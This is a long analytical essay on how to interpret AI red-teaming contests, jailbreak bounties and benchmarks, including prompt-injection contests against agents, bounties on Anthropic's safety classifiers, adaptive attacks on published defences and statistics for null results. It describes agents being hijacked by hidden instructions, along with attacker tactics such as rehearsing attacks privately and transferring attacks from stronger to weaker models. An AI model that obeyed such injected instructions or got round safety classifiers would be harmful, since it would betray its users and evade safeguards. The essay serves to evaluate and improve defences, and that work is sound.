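### A few people supply most of the data

In the 2026 contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues also found five families of successful attacks, meaning groups of near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. A single person wrote every attack in each of the four families that spanned the most scenarios, and nine people wrote the attacks in the fifth.

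The 2025 contest was larger, but its results also depended on its best players. The top ten made 8,955 separate breaks, at least 14% of the successes in a contest with almost 2,000 entrants. The top five tied at 924 each, presumably because the rules let no one score more. People this skilled could break every model, and the models differed only in how long that took. Across all entrants, about one in 68 chats broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, and about one in 15 broke Llama 3.3.

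This matters for the margins of error. Dziemian and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the three kinds of agent they tested:

| Kind of agent | Success rate | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools such as email or shopping software | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Writes and edits code | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

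The paper doesn't explain how the intervals were calculated, but their widths are roughly what the standard formula gives if the attempts are independent. If 50 people made most of the attempts, the results contain much less information than that formula assumes. Another 50 people, who favoured different methods of attack, might have produced quite different rates.

A standard correction for grouped data gives an idea of the size of the problem. When each person makes *m* attempts, and the results of any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

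1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If 50 people each made 1,800 attempts on one kind of agent and ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be about 19, and the intervals should be about 4.4 times as wide (the square root of 19). The interval for tool-using agents would run from about 4.2% to 5.4%. That is still clearly above the intervals for screen-operating and coding agents, but those two would overlap. The real correlation is unknown and might well be higher. The organisers could estimate proper intervals from their data by repeatedly drawing random sets of contestants, keeping each person's attempts together, and recalculating the rates each time.

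### Thousands of successes can come from a few tricks

A count of successes is also a poor measure of how many different flaws a model has. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed exact duplicates, but not rewordings. The clearest evidence comes from automated attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. The first found 7,132 working attacks and the second found 4,282. The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one collection, and tested both with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

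The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective new attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think the first program kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. The test was small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the unprotected model was already weak, but they saw the same pattern in three of the four set-ups they tried. A developer that reports training on 10,000 successful attacks may therefore have covered fewer weaknesses than one that trained on 1,000.

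Rewording also affects what we can conclude from how successes grow over time. In the 2026 contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), the paper's first author, sees "no sign of a plateau" in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, and concludes that more effort always produced more breaks.

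If each success the contest counted were a new flaw, a straight line would be alarming, because it would mean that 12,000 attempts had found only a small fraction of the flaws. But a contestant with one trick that works in one attempt out of 50 would also produce a straight line for as long as they kept rewording it. Some of the curves bent upwards partway through, and for two models the bends coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked in many scenarios. A graph of new families of attack, or of newly broken scenarios, would show much better whether the contestants were running out of ideas.

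### Which comparisons between models hold up

Two conclusions hold despite these problems. Every model in both contests has flaws of the kind contestants looked for, since one confirmed success against a model is enough to prove it has such a flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. The large differences between models are probably also real, if contestants tried about equally hard to break each one.

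Dziemian and colleagues took some care over that condition. They hid the models' names and shuffled them for each contestant, so nobody could deliberately go easy on a favourite company. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the success rate of attacks on a model had no clear relation to how many people attacked it. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% would remain even with wider margins of error, but I would not choose between two models based on a gap as small as the one between Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%.

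Judging errors alone can create small differences of this kind. Suppose attacks succeed in 1% of attempts against each of two models, but the judge wrongly counts 0.1% of failed attacks on the first model and 1% of failed attacks on the second as successes. The measured rates would be about 1.1% and 2%, so the second model would look nearly twice as vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe habit of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

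The two contests had broadly similar results, which makes those results more credible. Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates of successful attacks in both 2025 and 2026, even though the scenarios and winning condition differed. Anthropic co-sponsored the first contest and proposed the second, but the models' names were hidden, so it is hard to see how its involvement could have influenced the contestants.

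The rates themselves are not comparable across the two years. The best model's rate was 1.5% in 2025 and 0.5% in 2026, but the later contest allowed only hidden instructions and usually required the attack to go unnoticed. Rates from Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest will also be hard to compare with earlier ones because, according to Kahn, it added new scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan had published no results by early December. A lower rate in this contest could mean stronger models, harder scenarios or weaker attackers.

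Dziemian also concludes from the 2026 results that smarter models are not necessarily safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was capable but easy to hijack. The evidence for a general claim is weaker, because the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was −0.31 across only 13 models. The true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative, with smarter models much safer, to mildly positive.

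### Attacks transfer mostly downwards

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to measure transfer, which is how often an attack built for one model works on another. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open Chinese model, practically none worked on Opus 4.5 and about 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, though between 25% and 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. Similarly, in the 2025 contest, attacks on stronger models transferred best.

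Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit basic weaknesses in how all these models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be that an attack good enough to beat a strong model will usually beat a weak one too. The rates at which attacks transferred from stronger to weaker models are close to the highest one could expect, since many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first beaten. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next during the contest, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

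CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the American government institute that helped with the analysis, also stresses that attacks that work on stronger models often work on weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. An organiser with a small budget could therefore pay people to attack the strongest model, then try their successful attacks on all the others. Starting with the weaker models would reveal almost nothing about the strongest. For the same reason, criminals who practise on a free downloadable model will probably find few attacks that work on the best commercial ones. They would have to practise on the commercial models themselves, where the developer might notice them.

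### Why the rates are not frequencies of real attacks

Dziemian warns that a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but for a single agent this is true only if many of those inputs are attacks. Suppose an email agent reads 2,000 messages a day. If all of them were contest attacks, a 0.5% rate would mean ten hijackings a day. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the agent receives one every five days, and the same rate means one hijacking in about 1,000 days. Across a million such agents, there would still be about 1,000 hijackings a day.

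Even the success rate may not hold in real use, because contestants could see far more of the agent's work than most criminals could and did not have to get past the companies' extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to such attacks, and caution against treating the rates as measures of real-world security.

The contest may understate the danger in some ways, although "upper bound" is right about what the attackers could see. The rates include beginners' attempts and early experiments that participants never expected to work. The prizes totaled $40,000, while a successful fraud could be worth far more. Each attack also had a single turn to succeed, whereas a real attacker might send several emails that build on one another.

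Most importantly, a criminal can practise first, as the HackAPrompt entrants did. Anyone with an account can set up an agent, try hundreds of attacks on it in private, and send victims only the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A victim's agent would be in the middle of a different conversation, which should lower that figure by an unknown amount. But an attack that has already worked in testing could have a chance of success much closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

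## What it shows when nobody succeeds

When nobody meets the winning condition, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have been too few, too busy or too poorly paid to beat it. Anthropic's classifier tests are a good example because the company has run several since 2024, with different people, rules and versions of the system, and has published many of the numbers.

### Anthropic's first bounty and public challenge

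Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are trained on artificial examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the original design, one classifier checked each prompt and another checked the model's reply as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants and asked them to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

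Sharma and colleagues count 183 testers as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Usage logs and surveys suggest about 4,720 hours of testing, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions, and none gave full detail on more than five.

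One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a programming error was sending testers up to 128 more tokens, or about a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but a real attacker would have kept the answers. The null result therefore applies to the classifiers but not to the system around them, which failed.

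In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, which HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls teams, did so in the last two days and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

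If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have had a second null result, based on roughly 2,600 hours of work by hundreds of people (assuming they spread their hours evenly over the week). The prizes may have mattered too. Anthropic announced them on the third day, so the winners had only a few days to work for prize money.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also says that the 339 included only people who had already got an answer to the first question, so 1 in 339 overstates an ordinary entrant's chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The number who tried and got no answer is not public.

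### How the tested systems differed

The prototype in the first bounty refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too much for a commercial chatbot, and a filter that blocks nearly half of everything will also block many attacks. Anthropic then retrained the classifiers so that they added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The public challenge seems to have used a version like this. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had a lower target rate for wrongly blocking harmless requests, and the company warned in its safeguards report that they might be weaker than the ones people had attacked.

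*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. Testers again had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The oldest system had separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The next had an "exchange" classifier that read both together. The two-stage system used a low-compute classifier to screen conversations and passed suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production system replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

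| System and the model it protected | Queries by testers | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Production, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

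Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, which refused only 0.05% of real users' queries. Whether this counts as a null result depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the one high-risk flaw met that definition by producing answers to at least six of eight. Their main claim, that testers found no universal jailbreak, uses a stricter standard that requires answers to all eight.

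The production system's rate of 5.1 flaws per million queries, down from 18.7, is based on a single flaw found in 198,000 queries. If the system were no stronger than the one with separate classifiers, that many queries would turn up at most one flaw about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the exchange classifier, this would happen about 48% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions, and let people test without using up credits. People who don't have to spend credits may send more queries per idea, which would lower the number of flaws found per query even if the safeguard were no better.

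The two-stage system is the clearest example of how a null result can mislead. Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, one that gets the system to answer every question. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bounty on Anthropic's biology classifiers in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then set an automated attacker called Anvil on the same kind of task. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the company compared Anvil with the best human entries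 from bounties held between April and September, using eight challenges on each of three generations of classifiers. Anvil did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The human results alone would have made the classifiers look stronger than they were.

### How much 183 failures can rule out

Imagine that the 183 active testers in the first bounty were equally able, worked independently, and each had the same chance *p* of finding a winning jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁸³. If *p* were large, such a result would be very surprising, so the failures put a limit on it. Statisticians usually take the value of *p* at which the chance of no success falls to 5%. For *n* testers this gives

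(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

and for 183 testers the limit is about 1.6%. It applies to one person's chance, which is easy to forget. If 100 equally able attackers each had a 1.6% chance, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

The public challenge offers a more realistic guess at the true chance, since one entrant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If 1 in 339 had been the chance in the first bounty too, the probability of a null result would have been

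(1 − 1/339)¹⁸³ ≈ 58%

so the bounty would probably have ended with no winner anyway. Somebody who began by thinking it equally likely that nobody could break the system or that one tester in 339 could should have become only 63% confident that nobody could. That is a very small change of mind for two months of work and $95,000.

The challenge had one success among 339 people, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 1.4%. This is slightly lower than the 1.6% limit from the bounty that nobody won, because many more people took part in the challenge. Outsiders can learn more from a test with a few successes in a large, accurately counted group than from a null result in a small one.

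The same formula works with hours in place of people. A null result from 4,720 hours is compatible with one winning jailbreak for every 1,600 hours of work. For the production system, 1,736 hours with no jailbreak that answered all eight questions is compatible with one every 580 hours. In the public challenge, participants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours of testing would find nothing 63% of the time. The production system may well be much stronger than the one in the public challenge, but this null result does not establish that. Anthropic's null result for Fable 5, from a little over 1,000 hours, is compatible with one jailbreak about every 330 hours.

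### Why these sums are only illustrative

Anthropic chose the testers for their experience, available time and ethical judgement, so they were not a random sample of the people it is worried about. Most people who might want a weapon are probably worse at jailbreaking than this group, but a few could be far better or could pay for automated tools. The formula for 183 volunteers doesn't apply to those few.

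Effort also varied between people, which could change the result a great deal. The first bounty averaged about 26 hours per active tester, while the fastest winner in the public challenge needed 33. If jailbreaks of the prototype took at least as long, a typical tester stopped before having any real chance of finding one. If only 40 of the 183 worked for more than 33 hours, then only those 40 made a serious attempt, and the upper limit on a serious tester's chance of success rises from 1.6% to about 7%. For the same reason, a thousand hours of testing is a weaker test when split evenly among a hundred people than among twenty.

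The formula also assumes that testers fail independently. In practice, many start with the same well-known tricks, and a trick that fails for one tester will fail for most of the others, so fifty people who try the same trick provide little more evidence than one.

The 58% figure is also weak because it applies the challenge's success rate to the prototype. The prototype refused far more often than the version in the challenge and was presumably harder to break. The questions also differed, with ten on four kinds of weapon in the first bounty and eight on one kind in the challenge. If the prototype's true rate was well below 1 in 339, the chance of a null result was even higher than 58%.

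Some differences made the testers' job easier than an attacker's. In the challenge, an AI grader told people almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic reports that entrants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback to pass the sixth question. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal service it could look for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness those accounts were exploiting. Because of all these differences, nobody can turn a null result into a probability that a terrorist would fail. The calculations are still worth doing, because they show how weak the evidence would be even if every assumption held.

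### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see. One of their methods, capture-recapture, needs two separate searches. Take the homework chatbot again. Ana finds 12 ways to get finished essays out of it. Ben, who has not spoken to her, finds 10, and six of these are also on Ana's list. Ben has found half of the flaws that Ana found, so he probably finds about half of all flaws, and his 10 would then be half of the total:

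12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them, Ana and Ben found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. If only two flaws had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 60, with 40 still to find. Organisers could make this estimate with little extra work by splitting their testers into two groups that don't communicate and recording duplicate reports, which most bounties reject and never analyse.

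The Good–Turing estimate needs only one list. It answers a slightly different question, namely how likely the next try is to reveal something new:

chance that the next try shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tries

If nearly everything on the list has turned up many times, the search is probably close to finished, but if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each input corresponds to an animal, and each path it takes through the software's code to a species.

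In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a program that reads images. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would show a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, about 7 in a million. After a day it was below 1 in a million. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of paths. It starts with the number already found and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. After twelve hours, the fuzzer had covered an estimated 78% of the paths it could ever reach, and after a day, 98%. It had still not crashed the program after a week.

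Neither method seems much use for a null result. If Ana and Ben both find nothing, the first formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero, and with no flaws found, there are none that testers saw only once. Böhme gets around this by counting ordinary behaviour as well as crashes. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that when a test has exposed no error, the Good–Turing figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one.

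For a jailbreak bounty, the equivalent is to count partial successes. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on the homework chatbot and nobody gets all five essays. Reviewers sort the partial breaks into 14 kinds, of which six appeared once and three appeared twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 6 in 10,000, and the chance that it is the first complete win should be no higher. Chao1 estimates a total of 14 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 20 kinds, so about six have not yet been found, and one of them might be a complete win. Anthropic could have done this with the 113 reports from its first bounty, nearly all of which must have contained some attempt at a partial break. It published how many questions the reports answered but not how many techniques appeared only once.

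Böhme argues that this kind of estimate is possible because the rare things a test finds contain information about the things it missed. Some software researchers thought it was impossible, and he cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that a test with no failures gives no grounds for any confidence, however long it runs. Böhme checked his claim by fuzzing six programs for a total of more than eight months of computing time, and the estimates became more accurate as testing went on.

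### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

Both methods assume a fixed set of flaws, but AI developers keep changing their systems. Anthropic's bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later the company moved its participants to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Reports from before and after the move are about different sets of flaws, so combining them would give a meaningless total.

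The estimates also depend on how reviewers group reworded attacks. In Böhme's work a program sorts inputs by the path each one takes, but jailbreaks have no such label. A reviewer who treats every rewording as a new kind will see many kinds only once and conclude that most flaws are still undiscovered, while one who groups them broadly will conclude that the search is nearly complete. It would be sensible to publish the estimate under two or three ways of grouping.

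Capture-recapture works best when every flaw is about equally easy to find, but jailbreaks clearly are not. In the first bounty, the easiest question had more than 30 successful reports and the hardest had four. Ana and Ben will both find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The method misses the flaws that take 50 hours of skilled work to find, which are the ones a universal-jailbreak bounty is meant to uncover.

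A flaw also has to be visible when somebody hits it. An unreliable jailbreak or a mistaken judge can hide a success, whereas a crash is hard to miss. During the public challenge, the AI grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic later calculated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That share is small, but a complete win needs only one sequence of correct verdicts.

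The most serious problem is that the estimates only cover what the same search could eventually find. Böhme says this about his fuzzer, which can generate only certain inputs. People can generate anything, but in practice they try what they know, and what they know changes. The fuzzer's search also changes, since it builds on inputs that worked earlier. Ten minutes into one run, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would have tested 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteen-minute mark, but it had tested 83.3% by then because it had reached a new part of the code. Jailbreakers also build on what worked earlier, so the numbers collected before somebody finds a new technique are a poor guide to what comes next.

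This makes the estimates better evidence that a search is unfinished than that it is complete. A long list of partial breaks that appeared only once is a good reason to think more remain to be found, but a short list may only mean that this group of people has run out of ideas.

### Why new testers find what earlier ones missed

Individual researchers seem to run out of ideas, at least with ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed rewards from 35 public bounties on HackerOne. A researcher's chance of finding each further flaw in a programme fell quickly. Yet the total number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with twice as many people finding about 2.1 times as many flaws.

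Maillart and colleagues see this as support for an older theory of software testing, in which each person's skills and habits expose certain flaws and not others. After finding those, a person may search for another month with little success, because people can't easily change how they think. Somebody with different habits can find flaws the first person missed. The researchers therefore advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have already done well.

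The 2.1 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the data appear to include only researchers who earned a reward, so every additional person counted comes with at least one flaw. Programmes with many easy flaws probably also attract more people, which would produce the same pattern even if newcomers had no special advantage. The decline for individuals may also reflect people leaving for newer bounties. In the same study, existing programmes received fewer reports in months when others opened.

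Across the 35 programmes, the rate of finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/time^0.4, so a bounty would produce about a quarter as many finds in its thirty-second week as in its first. Some of this decline could be because participants had already found the easy flaws, and some because some of them had left. Either explanation is a problem for anyone relying on a long quiet period as evidence of safety.

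Anthropic's bounties draw partly on the same people each time. The May 2025 round started with participants from the year before and invited new ones to apply. Returning testers waste less time because they know the classifiers well, but they may have used up their best ideas on earlier versions. The February challenge brought in hundreds of people from outside, and they broke the system within a week. This is consistent with new testers having ideas that returning ones lack, but it doesn't prove it, because they were attacking a different version.

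### What a report of a null result must state

Outsiders can do none of these sums if the developer says only that nobody won. At a minimum they need the following:

| What to state | What it should include | How it matters in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many had access and how many made a serious attempt | Counting all 405 people invited to the first bounty would give an upper limit of 0.7% instead of 1.6% |
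| Skill | Past results, and whether testers had automated tools | Professors, paid red teamers and newcomers all took part in the first bounty |
| Hours | The total, and how many people worked long enough to have a chance | The quickest winner of the public challenge needed 33 hours |
| Access | Whether testers saw the design, the classifiers' scores or the judge's verdicts | Challenge entrants got quick feedback that attackers would lack |
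| Reward | The amount, when testers learned of it, and what partial success earned | Prizes in the challenge came two days after it opened |
| Rules | The winning condition, who judged, and any entries ruled out | A programming error gave one tester in the first bounty an apparent win that did not count |
| Version | The exact model and safeguards, and how often they refuse harmless requests | The first prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic |
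| Time since | When testing ended, and what has changed in the system and in known attacks | The 2025 bounty switched models four days after it closed |

A report of a null result should describe the testers' access in more detail than a single word such as "external". Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it showed government testers the scores its classifiers gave to each attack, and that this helped them find weaknesses faster. Long cooperation also let them find more complicated flaws than a single test would. A null result from people who had those scores for months would be much more convincing than one from people who saw only refusals for two weeks.

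A loose summary can misstate results that were originally reported correctly. In a 2026 post about the production system, Anthropic says it ran "a bug bounty program" on the first generation of classifiers in which people found one universal jailbreak. The bounty found none, and the jailbreak came from the public challenge, which tested a later version. Someone relying on the 2026 summary would be wrong about who took part, which rules applied and which system was tested, although Anthropic had published all of this correctly a year earlier.

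The date is the detail developers can most easily leave out, because a null result remains an accurate record of the test even as it becomes less relevant. Attackers learn, tools improve, and the developer changes the model. Anthropic designed its standing bounty partly to keep checking the safeguards it has deployed. A standing bounty is better than a single contest, provided the company also publishes how many people were actively testing in each period.

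## Comparison with benchmarks, automated attacks and expert red teams

Instead of paying a crowd to test a safeguard, a developer can run a stored list of attacks, have a program invent new ones, or bring in a small expert team. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried stored attacks, automated attackers and a paid contest on many of the same defences.

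### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to keep the model focused on the user's request. Others train the model on known attacks, put a separate filter around it, or run a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. The developers had mostly tested their defences with stored attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

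The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes to suit the defence. For each defence, they picked the type of automated attack they expected to work best, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist hijacking, was 96%, up from a reported 2%.

The next table compares one stored attack with an automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email. The last column shows how much ordinary work the agent could still do.

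| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stored attack / search | GPT-5 Mini: stored attack / search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |
| MELON (a hidden check) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% |

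The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked perfect. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore help this model somewhat, but the evidence is weak because the researchers ran the search once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

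Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. When the search succeeded, it typically needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The 12 defences did not include the layered classifiers that Anthropic tested in its own bounties, so the results don't show how those classifiers would have performed.

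### The contest on the same defences

More than 500 people joined the contest, which covered ten models and five defences. The top seven shared $14,600, and whoever found the shortest working attack in each challenge won another $200.

Contestants scored only if the agent took the harmful action and still finished the user's task, while an automated attack only had to cause the harmful action. The paper's main counts drop the extra condition, so they judge contestants and automated attacks by the same standard. But the contestants had spent their time on finding attacks that met the stricter standard and on making those attacks shorter.

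At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded in 20, or 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and the researchers think more runs would have improved its results considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A developer would therefore have had little reason to hire one contestant instead of running the search, unless it knew in advance who the best one was.

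### Why a fixed benchmark goes stale

The attacks in a benchmark are fixed and cannot change after a model refuses them, so a benchmark measures resistance to what attackers tried in the past. Developers also train their models on known attacks, so a model can learn to resist the benchmark's versions while reworded ones still work.

This can happen quickly, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI built to find prompt injections and then used to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed human attacks from the late-2025 contest on hijacking agents, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. (The automatic grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found a grading error.) GPT-Red then wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, and slightly under 4% of those worked.

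GPT-5.6 did worse on tests that used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole groups of tasks, all of which the researchers had withheld from its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, although unclear cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests. Someone who saw only the results for the replayed attacks would have thought the problem was solved less than a year after the contest. Even the 4% figure may make GPT-5.6 look more resistant than it is, because the model had trained on attacks by the same attacker used to test it.

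OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same work, acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to show differences between them. CAISI cites the same problem as a reason to run contests, since contestants can tailor their attacks to a particular model and defence.

### What benchmarks still do better

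Repeating a contest with the same people is almost impossible, because they have learned from the first one. A benchmark can be run unchanged on every version of a model, so it is much better for tracking progress. For example, Wallace and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on stored examples of a type of attack that GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Because both models faced the same attacks, a shortage of good contestants or a change in the rules cannot explain the difference.

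A benchmark costs little to repeat. A developer that changes its model every week can rerun a thousand stored attacks each time, paying only for computing, whereas each new contest needs new prize money. Benchmarks are therefore good for catching old weaknesses that return after an update.

People can also read a benchmark's test items to see what it covers. If it has 50 questions about fraud and none about stalking, a reader knows that a good score doesn't measure how a model handles stalking. A contest log shows what people happened to try, which may leave large gaps that nobody planned.

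Benchmarks are also the natural way to measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. In the AgentDojo results, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defence. A bounty that paid only for successful attacks would have made PIGuard look like the best of the four.

### Turning contest attacks into benchmark items

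Contests supply much of the material for new benchmarks. Organisers keep the attacks that worked, remove duplicates, and store each attack with the scenario it was written for. CAISI plans to use its data from the agent contest to improve its own security tests. OpenAI also replayed contest attacks against GPT-5.6.

Most successful attacks were made against the models that were easiest to break. Only 1.6% of the successful attacks that the agent contest's organisers reran had originally worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model. Attacks on weak models rarely transfer to strong ones, so a benchmark built from a random sample of successful attacks is mostly too easy for the best models.

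Suppose a benchmark has 100 stored attacks, 98 of which work only on weak models. A strong model that resists all 100 scores 100%, and one that resists only those 98 scores 98%. The scores look almost the same, although the second model failed against every attack that could test a strong model.

Keeping only the attacks that beat the strongest model creates a different bias, because that model will probably do worse on them than an equally strong rival that nobody attacked as hard. It would be fairer to take a similar number of successful attacks on each of several strong models and publish a separate score for each group. The small public sample of attacks from the agent contest is no substitute, because the organisers chose attacks that had already failed on every closed commercial model.

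### People against programs

The largest early comparison of manual and automated attackers comes from Crucible, a website where people try to make language models reveal hidden information or otherwise break their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

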